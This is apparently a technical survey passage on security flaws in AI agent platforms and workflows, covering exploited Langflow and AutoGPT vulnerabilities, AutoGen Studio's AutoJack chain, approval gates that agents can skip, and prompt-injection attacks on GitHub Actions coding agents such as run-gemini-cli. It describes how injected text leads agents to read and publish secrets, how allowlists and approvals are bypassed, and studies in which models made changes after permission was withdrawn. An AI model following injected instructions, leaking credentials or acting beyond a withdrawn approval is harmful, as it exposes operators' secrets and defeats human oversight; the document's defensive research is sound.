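The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. VulnCheck keeps a similar list. The table shows when each organisation added the Langflow flaws that CISA had listed by late August 2026. It also includes CVE-2026-5027, which CISA had not listed by then.

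| Flaw | Type | VulnCheck's list | CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code check without a login | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Faulty check of a request's origin | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Code from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Caller replaces a public flow | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
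| CVE-2026-5027 | Upload writes outside its folder | 8 June 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Caller runs another user's flow | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login, then code execution | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

CISA gave agencies until 8 April to address CVE-2026-33017, according to GCVE (2026), six days before the stable fix existed. The entry covers this gap with an instruction for agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation is available.

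The listing of 7 July was Langflow's fourth in CISA's catalogue. The first, also recorded in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), was 14 months older, so *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) is wrong to call the July listing the first for an AI agent platform. VulnCheck had added four other Langflow flaws earlier in 2026, including one not in the table, so CVE-2026-5027 was at least the fifth that attackers exploited that year, although The Stack calls it the third.

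A flaw's absence from the catalogue also doesn't mean it is safe to ignore. CISA had listed only six of the 12 Langflow flaws that VulnCheck identified as exploited, and it was five months behind on CVE-2026-0770. SecurityWeek reported that VulnCheck soon saw attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, with more than 360 attempts on its decoys in Britain. In September CISA added flaws in Kestra, another workflow server, and LiteLLM, which passes requests to model providers, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

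### Running another user's flow

CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in Langflow user run another user's flow without injecting any code. Langflow has an endpoint that imitates OpenAI's API, so software written for OpenAI's models can call a flow instead. The caller puts the flow's ID in the field that normally holds the model's name. Langflow checked that the caller had logged in, but not that the flow belonged to them.

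Suppose two shops share a Langflow server, and each has a flow that answers questions about its orders. An employee of one shop who learned the ID of the other's flow could run it. The flow would run exactly as the other shop built it, using that shop's stored password for its order database.

Web developers call this an insecure direct object reference. The caller names an object, and the program fetches it without checking the caller's right to it. OWASP ranks the same mistake, under the name broken object-level authorisation, as the top risk for programming interfaces. The repair is to make the owner part of the search:

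```
find the flow where id = requested_id
find the flow where id = requested_id and owner = caller
```

Langflow already did this when a caller gave a flow's name instead of its ID, so the omission looks like an oversight in one branch of the code. OSV's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) lists 1.9.1 as the fixed version, while NVD's description lists 1.9.2.

In a typical web application, this mistake exposes a record, such as another user's invoice. A flow can also take actions, and the caller supplies its input, so someone who reaches another user's flow can try to write input that makes its model reveal data or call a tool that the owner did not mean to share. The request looks like any other call in the server's log unless the log also records who owns the flow.

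An attacker can't guess a flow's ID, which contains 122 random bits. On 25 June 2026, Sysdig watched an operator get IDs from the endpoint that lists flows, then run those flows with a request to leak API keys. Clark calls this the first known exploitation of the flaw and doesn't report that any keys leaked.

The operator may not have needed the flaw. They had tried Langflow's automatic login a few minutes earlier. If it worked, they were a superuser and might have been allowed to run the listed flows anyway.

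The same operator spent far more effort on CVE-2026-33017, although its score was lower (9.3 against 9.9). According to Clark, this is because running arbitrary code on a server with a single owner already gives an attacker everything that running a flow could. On a hosting platform that isolates each customer's code, however, an attacker who runs Python is confined to their own sandbox, while the platform processes a request to run somebody else's flow as normal, which bypasses the isolation.

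The score has since fallen to 8.4 because the current record lists a higher attack complexity, which better reflects the need for an ID. The score still doesn't account for whether other customers share the server, which determines most of the risk.

### Uploads that choose their own path

CVE-2026-5027 was in a Langflow endpoint for uploading files. The endpoint used the caller's file name without removing the sequences that mean "go up one folder", so an attacker could write a file anywhere the server process was allowed to write. This is path traversal, the same weakness as in LangChain's `load_prompt`, except that the attacker writes a file instead of reading one. As with Semantic Kernel's download function, writing a file to the right place can be enough to run code.

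Lahav tried path traversal on another of Langflow's upload endpoints and failed. The server names each file after a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's content, so the caller can't choose the name. But the endpoint required no login, so a stranger could fill the disk (CVE-2026-7528).

The security firm Tenable reported CVE-2026-5027 in January. The Stack gives 1.9.0 as the version that fixed it, while Daily Security Review gives 1.10.0. VulnCheck's decoy ran 1.6.9, which is older than both, so the attack on it doesn't show which is right. The difference doesn't matter to an operator who installs 1.13.0 for the later flaws.

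That decoy had automatic login turned on, so an attacker needed no password. The attacker opened a first session on 20 May and ten days later ran the program that collects credentials. VulnCheck's timeline records no investigation until 8 June. If an intruder can stay on a security firm's own decoy for 19 days, an ordinary operator might not notice one.

Lahav also found that Langflow's document parser followed links inside uploaded archives (CVE-2026-7524). Anyone who could upload documents to a chatbot could include a link that looked like a document but pointed to a file on the server. The parser would then copy that file's contents into the chatbot's document store, and the attacker could ask the chatbot for them. On servers that keep the superuser's password in an environment variable, this could reveal the password and so lead to code execution.

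### AutoJack and the local machine

Many developers run agent tools on their own computer and restrict them to connections from that computer (localhost). This blocks other machines on the network but not web pages, because any page the user opens can run JavaScript in the browser, which is on the same computer. Attackers have used this against local services for years. The usual defences are a login and a check of the `Origin` header, which identifies the site that made the request.

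Microsoft (2026) gave the name AutoJack to a chain of three weaknesses it found in AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out agents built with its AutoGen framework. The chain ended at an endpoint that starts tool servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The caller specified which program to start, and AutoGen Studio started it without checking that it was a tool server. The general login system skipped this endpoint because its designers expected the endpoint to check callers itself, but it didn't. The remaining protection was to accept connections only from localhost.

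In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent opened the page in its own browser on the same computer, and the page's JavaScript connected to AutoGen Studio and made it start the Windows calculator. The script didn't need to deceive the model, so even a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions would not have stopped the attack.

Microsoft says the agent's browser passed the origin check because it ran on the local machine. That doesn't seem to fit how browsers work, because the Origin header names the site a page came from, regardless of who opened the page. A working check should therefore have refused the connection. Microsoft classifies the weakness as missing origin validation, so the server may not have checked this kind of connection at all. The explanation does hold for an agent that runs its own code, because that code can put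 anything in the header.

The fix removes the program's name from the connection request. A caller must first submit the name through a separate endpoint, which goes through the normal login system, and then connect using a random ID issued by the server. As with Langflow's fix, the server no longer accepts a definition in the same request that runs it. However, AutoGen Studio can also run without a login, and Microsoft doesn't mention a list of permitted programs among the fixes, although it recommends one to other developers. Without a login, another program on the machine could perhaps still submit a command of its choice.

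Few people were exposed. Microsoft states that no version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, ever included the endpoint, but it describes inspecting only the stable release, 0.4.2.2. OffSeq's *AutoJack* lists two affected pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless a user asks for them, so an ordinary installation was safe by either account.

Langflow's automatic login carries a similar risk. Intruder notes that its permissive cross-origin rules could expose the superuser token to unintended websites. A page that the owner visits might therefore obtain the token even if the Langflow server accepts no connections from the internet.

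### What remains after the patch

Upgrading the software doesn't restore data that an attacker has changed or make stolen keys useless. CVE-2026-33497 let a stranger read the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens, and CrowdSec saw 275 addresses trying to exploit the flaw in August 2026. Anyone who copied the key could still make valid tokens after the upgrade, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key too.

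Stored flows have the same problem. The fix for CVE-2026-33017 restricts the public endpoint to running flows from the database, which is safe if no one has tampered with them. An attacker who ran code before the upgrade could have added a few lines to a saved flow, and the patched server would run them for every visitor. Operators need to compare their flows with a copy from before the intrusion.

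Agent memory is harder to check than a flow, whose code an operator can compare line by line. Ruflo, which coordinates teams of coding agents, lets them keep notes between sessions. Callahan reports a flaw in Ruflo with the maximum score of 10.0, though without a published CVE number. If an attacker uses such a flaw to plant a false note, the agents can keep reading it after the upgrade and may treat it as something they learned themselves. An operator may struggle to find the note because it may be one plausible sentence among thousands.

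Paperclip, another server for managing teams of agents, appears in VulnCheck's *New exploits for FOSSBilling, Apache Solr, Langflow, Pyquokka FlightServer, ThemeFusion Avada Builder* (2026), a notice of exploits the firm had written that week. VulnCheck therefore had a working attack in June 2026, but the listing doesn't show that anyone had used it against a real server. For either product, an operator who finds signs of an intrusion would have to restore the agents' memory from an earlier backup, losing whatever they had legitimately stored since, or clear it.

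## Checks that a workflow can skip

Langflow's missing ownership check let people run flows they did not own. Even when an authorized person runs a workflow, it can reach a sensitive action without the approval its owner required.

### What makes a gate sound

A gate protects an action only if every path from the start of the workflow to the action passes through the gate, and if the gate covers the exact arguments that the action later uses.

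In graph theory, the first condition is called dominance. An approval step dominates a payment step if every path from the start to the payment goes through the approval. A program can test this by deleting the approval from the graph and searching from the start. If the search still reaches the payment, some path avoids the approval.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for running this test on workflows written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. The tool extracts the workflow's graph, removes every step where a person makes a decision, and looks for a route to a sensitive tool. The search takes a fraction of a second even for graphs with thousands of steps.

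The tool's basic check is much weaker, because it only tests whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. Ten of 18 test workflows failed it. The researchers wrote all 18 and included known mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how common missing approvals are. Even the stronger check accepts any human step on the path, including one where somebody only approves the wording of an email. In LangGraph, the tool recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called `manager_approval` and could accept an automatic step that a dishonest author had named `human_review`.

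Agentproof also lets developers write rules about the order of events, but one of the paper's examples has the order backwards. The "Deploy approval" rule is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where `F` means "at some later point", so a workflow that deploys software first and asks for approval afterwards would satisfy it.

### A shortcut for small payments

Suppose the shop also uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The workflow has four steps:

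```
read invoice → prepare → approve → pay
```

In the prepare step, the model writes a payment order with the supplier's account number and the amount. A staff member approves the order, and ordinary code sends it to the bank. The workflow has only one path, so it can't reach the payment without passing through the approval.

The staff get tired of approving small bills, and the developer adds a shortcut. The model now also writes a short summary of each order, and the workflow skips the approval if the summary gives an amount under $100:

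```
read invoice → prepare → approve → pay
               prepare → pay            (if summary.amount < 100)
```

The workflow can now reach the payment without going through the approval. The owner accepts this for small amounts, but the condition checks the amount in the summary, while the shop pays the amount in the order. The model writes both after reading the invoice, so whoever wrote the invoice may be able to influence them. If injected text makes the model write 90 in the summary and 900 in the order, the shop pays $900 without approval.

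The developer could remove the shortcut. To keep it, they should make the condition read the amount from the payment order, so that the workflow checks the same number the bank receives. An attacker could still collect $90 per invoice and send 20 invoices, so the shortcut also needs a daily limit and a list of supplier accounts that staff have entered by hand.

These checks belong inside the payment function because every path to a payment ends there, including any a developer adds later. The function can then reject an order of $100 or more that has no approval, regardless of which steps ran earlier.

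### A retry that pays a different amount

Now suppose the developer removes the shortcut and adds a retry instead. When the bank rejects a payment, the model reads the error message and revises the order, perhaps to correct an account number:

```
read invoice → prepare → approve → pay
               pay → revise → pay       (after an error)
```

Every path from the start still passes through the approval, so the deletion test detects no problem. But if staff approve $480 and the model then changes the amount to $4,800 while revising the order, the shop pays a sum that nobody approved.

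The developer can fix this by tying the approval to the contents of the order. When a staff member approves an order, the workflow records its account number, amount, currency and invoice number. The payment function compares the order with this record and does not pay if any of these details differ. A revised order then has to go back for approval.

The deletion test could have found this flaw if its search had started at the revise step, because a path leads from there to the payment without passing through the approval. In general, every path to the payment from a step that can write the order needs an approval, but a tool can test this only if it knows which steps can write the order. Agentproof's graph lists the tools that each step uses but not the data it changes.

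Even a retry with the same amount can pay the supplier twice, if the connection to the bank fails after the first payment has gone through. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for controlling what agents may do, with single-use permits that would prevent this. Each permit names one operation and its exact arguments, and a call uses up its permit even if the tool fails. The workflow then needs a new approval to try again, which gives staff a chance to check whether the first payment arrived.

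The paper proves that every protected call must use up a matching permit issued earlier in the same task. The proof can't establish that the person who issued the permit read the order properly. The rule also causes more interruptions, because even a harmless temporary error requires another approval.

### Actions with a second entrance

The payment workflow's graph shows every route to the payment, but on a real server a caller may be able to trigger the same action without going through the graph. AutoGPT, which began as a single autonomous agent and is now a platform where users build workflows from blocks, had three such flaws in the first half of 2026.

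AutoGPT had a block for developers that writes Python code to the server and runs it. The developers of AutoGPT had disabled this block, but the endpoints for running a single block did not check whether it was disabled. MITRE's *AutoGPT is Vulnerable to RCE via Disabled Block Execution* (2026) explains that any user with an account could therefore run code on the server. The default settings for self-hosted servers let attackers create an account themselves. Version 0.6.44 fixed the flaw.

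Two weeks after that record, NVD's *CVE-2026-26020* reported the reverse problem. The endpoint for single blocks now enforced the mark, but the code that validated graphs did not, so a user could run the disabled block by putting it in a graph. Version 0.6.48 fixed this.

The third flaw let users run any block for free until version 0.6.59. AutoGPT checked a user's credit balance when it ran a graph, but not when a user called a block directly, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45023* (2026). In all three cases, a check inside the function that runs a block would have covered both routes.

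The first two flaws have identical ratings for access and harm. The first has a severity score of 8.6, lower than the second's 9.4, only because its score takes into account that the known exploit was a proof of concept. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45023*, an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, gives the credit flaw a score of 5.4.

The credit flaw's official category is CWE-841, "Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow", in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The category covers software that requires someone to perform several actions in order but doesn't make sure that they do. MITRE's example is a file server that checks a user's login before sending a file but not before listing a directory. Real file servers had this flaw long before agent frameworks existed.

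The mistake behind the two disabled-block flaws was almost the same, but their records list faulty authorisation instead of CWE-841, so a search for that category would miss them. MITRE notes that there has been too little research on how to classify such business-logic flaws.

The category also fits agents imperfectly. It applies when an outside actor skips a step, while a separate category, CWE-696, covers software that performs its own actions in the wrong order. When the shop's agent takes the shortcut, the workflow software chooses the next step based on a number that an outsider may have influenced, so each category describes part of the problem.

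### Approvals that don't match the action

The changed retry resembles a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it. MITRE's *CWE-367* describes a privileged program that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. An attacker can replace the file with a link to another one between the two operations. Using a file handle would be safer because it keeps referring to the same file even if the name later points to a different one.

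An approval has the same weakness if it refers to something by name. If staff approve "invoice 118" and the supplier can still edit the invoice, the approval may apply to an amount the staff never saw. Later edits don't affect the approval if staff instead approve a stored copy with a fixed amount.

However, most mismatches between approval and action may not involve a change after the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 repaired vulnerabilities in which an agent product acted outside the scope of an approval or policy. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, a user of the agent OpenClaw approved a script, and the agent ran it after somebody had rewritten it.

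In the other 12 cases, the approval never covered the action. The coding tool Cursor showed a user a command but hid some of its arguments. Claude Code, another coding tool, let a user approve a plugin at one exact version, then ran the latest code from a branch with the same name. Rechecking for changes just before the action would not have helped in these cases. The information shown to the person, the contents of the approval record and the input to the tool all have to match.

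Thirteen of the 17 vulnerabilities were in OpenClaw, so the proportions may differ in other products. Five of the 17 involved a change, and the vendors put four of those in MITRE's time-of-check category, but none of the other 12. Anyone who looks for faulty approvals only under that category will therefore miss most of those in this sample.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 agent tasks by hand and found that 56 included a step that relied on something the agent had read earlier, such as a calendar entry. These are only potential flaws, because an attacker would still need a way to change that information after the agent read it and before the step used it.

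In one set of tests, Lilienthal and Hong combined the check and the later action into a single tool, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It also can't help with human approval, where the gap may last overnight.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security for coding agents, lists only two papers on this problem. One of them found this kind of flaw in ten open-source browser agents. The flaw occurs because a web page can change after an agent plans an action but before it acts.

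### Checking again at the moment of payment

Frameworks differ in how firmly they tie an approval to an action. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval component matches a person's decisions to the waiting tool calls by their position in the list. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, runs all waiting actions once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the outside world when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each decision to the identifier of the call and a fingerprint of its arguments, which should catch a change to an argument, such as an amount.

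Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action should check that the action is authorized at the moment the change becomes permanent. The service must confirm that the exact action has a valid approval, the facts behind the approval are still true, any required earlier steps are complete, and the workflow has not been cancelled. It does the check and the change as one operation, so nothing can happen between them.

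All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose staff approve the first version of an invoice. The supplier then sends a second version, which staff approve and later reject, but nobody withdraws the first approval. A payment function might check separately whether a valid approval exists and whether staff ever approved the current version. Both checks pass, but they rely on different approvals, and no valid approval covers the second version.

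The model can't be relied on to do this checking. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which the owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact that it depended on, while the agent was working. The prompt told the models to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change for four of them:

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
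|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

The stronger models nearly always stopped when they received notice of the change. Without notice, they sometimes had no way to find out about it. In other cases they could have discovered it with their tools, but they often went ahead anyway.

Ordinary measures of success can hide this failure. Santos-Grueiro also ran three tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, withdrawing the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models made the change anyway in every run. The official scoring program counted all of these runs as successes because it checks only the final state of the database.

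A check in the service stopped every unauthorised change in the tests. The design guaranteed this, because the service and the researcher's scoring applied the same rule. The more useful result is that the check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50. The check also covers only the facts on its list. If the shop's developer forgets to include the supplier's bank details, a change to them won't invalidate the approval.

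### Borrowed authority

The original confused deputy was a compiler on a shared computer. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which contained the company's billing records. A user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

The compiler had authority from both the user and the computer's owner, but no way to specify which it was using. Hardy considered making it reject the billing file's name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. His solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

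The shop could use the same idea for payments. The approval step would produce a signed, single-use payment order, and the payment function would accept nothing else. The order would both state what to pay and authorize the payment. This would fix both the shortcut and the retry, because an order that skipped approval would have no signature and a revised order would no longer match its signature. The shop would have to keep the signing key where the model and its tools can't reach it.

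Delegation between agents creates the same confusion as in Hardy's compiler. For example, one agent might read invoices without access to the bank, while a second makes payments. If the first agent passes on an instruction from an invoice, the second carries it out with its own authority. Withholding the bank password from the first agent gives little protection if the second does whatever the first asks.

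### Tests on four frameworks

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, tested such failures in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. The paper reports 12 experiments, all with OpenAI's model gpt-4o-mini. These are the main results on authorisation:

| Experiment | Without an effective check | Control that worked |
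|---|---|---|
| Tool chaining | All four read a secret file | None reported |
| File link changed after a check | All four read a private file | None reported |
| Delegated request to read a file | All four revealed a secret | Check the sender's right to delegate |
| Forged approval | All four created a forbidden file | Structured record of the approved action |

In the tool-chaining experiment, the agent's task was to summarise a report. The agent also received a malicious instruction to read a secret file, encode the contents and write them to another report. It had tools for all of these operations. All four frameworks let it read the secret, although not every agent completed the later steps. Because such an agent chooses the order of its tools as it runs, there is no fixed graph in which to place a gate. The check has to be in the tool that reads files, and it has to take the current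 task into account.

The experiment with the changed link repeats MITRE's example of the privileged program. After the application checked that a link led to a permitted file, the researchers pointed the link at a private file, and the agent read it. An attacker would need to be able to change links in the permitted folder. In AutoGen, one agent checked the path and another read the file, but this separation didn't help because the second agent relied on the first agent's check.

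In the delegation experiment, an agent extracted a request from a project summary and passed it to another agent that had permission to read files. The protected version checked whether the first agent had the right to delegate the request. If not, the application removed the request and withheld the file-reading tool, and the secret stayed safe in all four frameworks.

The forged approval was a message containing a false statement that a reviewer had authorised an action. The protected version ignored such statements and required a record containing the approved action, the file name and a request identifier. This record ties the approval to the action's arguments, as in the repaired retry.

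Controls at the point of execution also worked. When injected text led the LangChain agent to request harmful shell commands, the approval step stopped them before they ran. The other three agents didn't request them. All four protected setups also blocked file paths that led outside the permitted folder, either by resolving the full path first or by using a sandbox.

In another experiment, a planning agent passed a dangerous command to an agent that could run commands, and only a filter for that type of command blocked the command. Attackers have often got past shell-command filters, so this result is weaker evidence of safety than the delegation check.

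Lazer and colleagues wrote the checks and the unsafe handoffs themselves, using each framework's features, and they caution that the results describe these particular setups. The matching results across frameworks are therefore not very surprising, but they do show that none of the four added the missing check automatically.

The results are also limited evidence about current agents because they come from gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and models differ greatly in how readily they follow harmful instructions. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden tool call in at least 99% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A check outside the model rejected every unauthorised call.

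A newer model might refuse the tool-chaining instruction or the delegated request, but the changed link should still work against one, because the agent was only reading the report the user asked for.

### Whether the framework or the application is at fault

Researchers disagree about the main source of these flaws. In May 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a test of two versions of the same investment assistant, one built with CrewAI and the other with AutoGen. The team ran the same nine attacks on both, including theft of a cloud access token and of other customers' transaction histories. It blamed most of the weaknesses on insecure application design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and concluded that neither framework was inherently vulnerable.

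Microsoft's security researchers, who found the flaws in Semantic Kernel, emphasize the frameworks more. Many applications share framework code, so a single defect can expose every application that uses the affected feature.

Unit 42's test was not well suited to finding framework defects. Both assistants had the same instructions, models and tools, and one tool contained an SQL injection flaw. An attack on that tool should work no matter which framework calls it. The test shows that a badly designed application can be insecure on either framework, but it doesn't show that the frameworks are sound. Microsoft did find a few serious framework flaws, but its findings don't show what share of all flaws they represent.

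Responsibility for a skipped check depends on the flaw. The shop's shortcut is the application developer's mistake, because no framework could know which payments the owner wants to approve. AutoGPT's disabled block was the platform's mistake, and users had no reason to expect the block to run. Responsibility for the retry is shared, because the application developer defined the retry path, but a framework that by default tied approvals to arguments would have stopped the changed payment.

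One of Unit 42's attacks exploits a flaw much like Langflow's missing ownership check. A customer asks for a transaction by its number, and the tool returns it without checking that it belongs to that customer. The request looks normal, so a filter has nothing suspicious to detect. This is the only one of the nine attacks for which Unit 42 doesn't recommend stricter prompts or content filters. It recommends testing the tool for vulnerabilities instead.

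Attackers can also get past human approval of commands. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm did this in three popular agents by misusing commands that the agents' developers had approved in advance.

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main protection. If developers can't use one, it suggests giving each tool its own handler that validates the model's input, builds the command itself, and prevents the input from changing the command's options. The firm considers a list of approved commands fundamentally flawed without a sandbox, and advises developers who still use such a list to keep it very short and review it regularly. It also recommends logging every command and asking the user again if a series of tool calls looks suspicious.

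## Agents inside code-repository automation

Many software projects deliberately let strangers start their automated workflows. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, anyone with an account can usually report a problem in a public project by opening an issue, or propose a code change by opening a pull request. Either action can start an agent that has access to the project's credentials.

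### How a GitHub Actions workflow runs

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A project's maintainers store a workflow definition in the repository and list the events that start the workflow, such as a new issue or comment. When one of these events happens, GitHub runs the workflow's jobs on machines called runners. Each job is a series of steps, and each step is either a shell script or an Action, a packaged program that projects can reuse.

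GitHub gives every job its own credential, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. According to GitHub's documentation, this token works only in the workflow's repository and expires when the job finishes. Maintainers can also give a job stored secrets, such as a model provider's key. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a job normally shares one trust domain, so any program on the runner may be able to find those secrets.

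The event that starts a workflow affects what the job can access. A pull request from an outsider normally starts a job with a read-only token and no secrets. Jobs started by issues or comments don't have these restrictions, even though outsiders can write those too.

### Issue titles in shell scripts

Agents were not the first way for outside text to take over these workflows. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, describes scripts that copied an issue's title into a variable like this:

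```
run: |
  title="${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

GitHub evaluates the expression in braces and pastes the result into the script before the shell starts. Suppose someone opens an issue with the title `Page shows "not found"`. The shell receives this line:

```
title="Page shows "not found""
```

The second quotation mark ends the string, and the shell tries to run a program called `found`. No such program exists, so the step fails, but an attacker could write a title that contains a real command. Branch names can include commands too, even though they can't contain spaces.

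The repair is to put the title in an environment variable:

```
env:
  TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
run: |
  title="$TITLE"
```

The script is now the same for every issue, and the shell treats the issue's title as a value, just as a database treats the input to a parameterised query.

An attacker who could run commands on the runner could steal the job's token. The token's short life gave little protection, because an attacker could automate the theft. Lobacevski wrote a demonstration server that immediately used a stolen token to change a file in the repository.

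Lobacevski also found that an Action from the software company Atlassian evaluated comments twice, much as n8n's forms did five years later. The Action had its own template language, but Atlassian mistakenly told users in the documentation to insert comments with a GitHub expression.

### Why quoting doesn't protect an agent

Suppose the maintainers now pass each new issue to an agent that suggests a label. They put the issue text in an environment variable, so the shell never interprets it as code. But the agent reads the text unchanged, so prompt injection still works, and an agent with a shell tool can run the attacker's command itself.

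Agents also make outside text harder to trace. GitHub's *Script injections* lists the event fields that a workflow author should distrust, including titles, descriptions and labels, and the author can search a script for them. But an agent can fetch more comments and files while it runs, which need not appear in the workflow definition.

### JAW's search for hijackable workflows

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe JAW, a tool they built to find workflows in which an outsider can make the agent misuse its access. They collected 112,568 workflows from 55,684 active GitHub repositories, along with 9,154 public templates for n8n. JAW could hijack 4,174 of the GitHub workflows and eight of the n8n templates. The GitHub cases involved 15 widely used Actions, including the official ones for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen and Cursor.

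JAW first looks for a path from an event that an outsider can cause to a step that starts an agent. Most paths have conditions. For example, a comment may have to begin with the agent's name, or its author may have to be a project member. The conditions for one path can be in several languages and repositories. JAW collects them and uses a constraint solver to create an event that satisfies them all. If JAW can't analyse part of a path, it classifies the path as unknown, so the study may have missed some vulnerable workflows.

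JAW then runs the workflow with unique markers in the fields an outsider controls, and intercepts the request to the model. The markers show which fields reach the prompt, how the workflow changed them, and what warnings surround them.

To learn what the agent can do, JAW replaces the model's replies with its own tool calls and records which ones the agent carries out. This is more informative than reading the list of tools in the prompt, because an agent may offer a tool but block most uses of it. Finally, a language model uses this information to write an attack and revises it after each failure.

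The researchers ran these attacks in private copies of the repositories, with made-up secrets. A leak counted only if the exact secret appeared where an outsider could see it, such as in a public comment. JAW could use a model to help decode a disguised secret, but the result still had to match the original. A leak confirmed this way is much stronger evidence than showing that outside text reaches a prompt. It doesn't establish how much harm each real project faced, because the copies lacked the real secrets and GitHub keeps some protective settings outside the files that the researchers copied.

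The 4,174 workflows are 3.7% of the GitHub sample. That sample included workflows of every kind, so the share among workflows that run an agent must be higher. The n8n figure is below 0.1%, but it covers published templates, not workflows that companies built for themselves. In the n8n cases described in the paper, a chat message led the agent to misuse a tool for running SQL or shell commands, so the attacker didn't need to escape n8n's expression engine.

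An outsider's text can reach the agent even when a maintainer starts it. The maintainer may ask the agent to handle an issue that contains an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent reads. The outsider may also edit the issue after the maintainer has checked it but before the agent reads it, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

An attack had to overcome both the model's refusals and any restrictions in the Action's code. Fendley and colleagues compared JAW with two general methods for overcoming refusals, using nine combinations of Action and model. The general methods succeeded only against the one Action that had no restrictions in code. JAW succeeded in all nine combinations, after an average of 2.3 to 6 attempts, but failed in four when the researchers withheld information about which tools worked. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both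 from 2025, and newer models may be harder to manipulate.

When the paper appeared, the researchers' reports had led to seven acknowledgments and seven fixes or mitigations. Google, Anthropic and GitHub were among the companies that paid bounties. One affected repository belonged to Langflow, whose server also had many flaws of its own. Fixing a shared Action can protect many projects at once, but only if their workflows use the new version.

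Three of the researchers had already disclosed attacks in April on Claude Code Security Review, the Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The first two tools also appear in JAW's results.

### How run-gemini-cli leaked credentials

Google's run-gemini-cli is a GitHub Action that runs Gemini CLI in a repository's workflows for tasks such as sorting issues and reviewing code. Fendley and colleagues could make it leak credentials because three conditions were present together.

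First, outside text reached the prompt. The workflow inserted an issue or comment that began with `@gemini-cli` into a template, under a heading that marked the text as user input and a warning that it was untrusted.

The agent also had access to credentials. Gemini CLI removed them from the environment of the commands it started, and an allowlist permitted only a few commands, such as those for reading and searching files. But the agent's own process still held the credentials, and a permitted command could read that process's data.

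Finally, the agent could publish what it found by posting a comment on the public issue.

Removing any one of these conditions would have stopped the leak. The warning only made the model less likely to follow the text, and the allowlist permitted commands that looked harmless but could read a secret. Google fixed the flaw and paid a bounty.

Google had fixed two other flaws in April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates them 10.0, the maximum severity score. In a mode called "yolo", Gemini CLI ignored the details of its allowlist, so a workflow set to permit only `echo`, which prints text, permitted every command. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it also trusted settings in the folder it was working on, even if they came from an outsider's pull request. Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws, but projects that had set the Action to use an older version had to change that setting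 themselves.

In *My Agentic Trust Issues*, Lisichkin (2026) reports for Pillar Security that an outsider could have exploited these flaws through a single public issue to take over the gemini-cli repository. However, enforcing the allowlist would not have stopped JAW's attack, which used only permitted commands.

### The same instruction in three places

Besides text that people post, coding agents in these workflows read error messages from the tests they run and the services they call, and use these messages to decide what to repair. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who controls one of those services can use its error messages to direct the agent.

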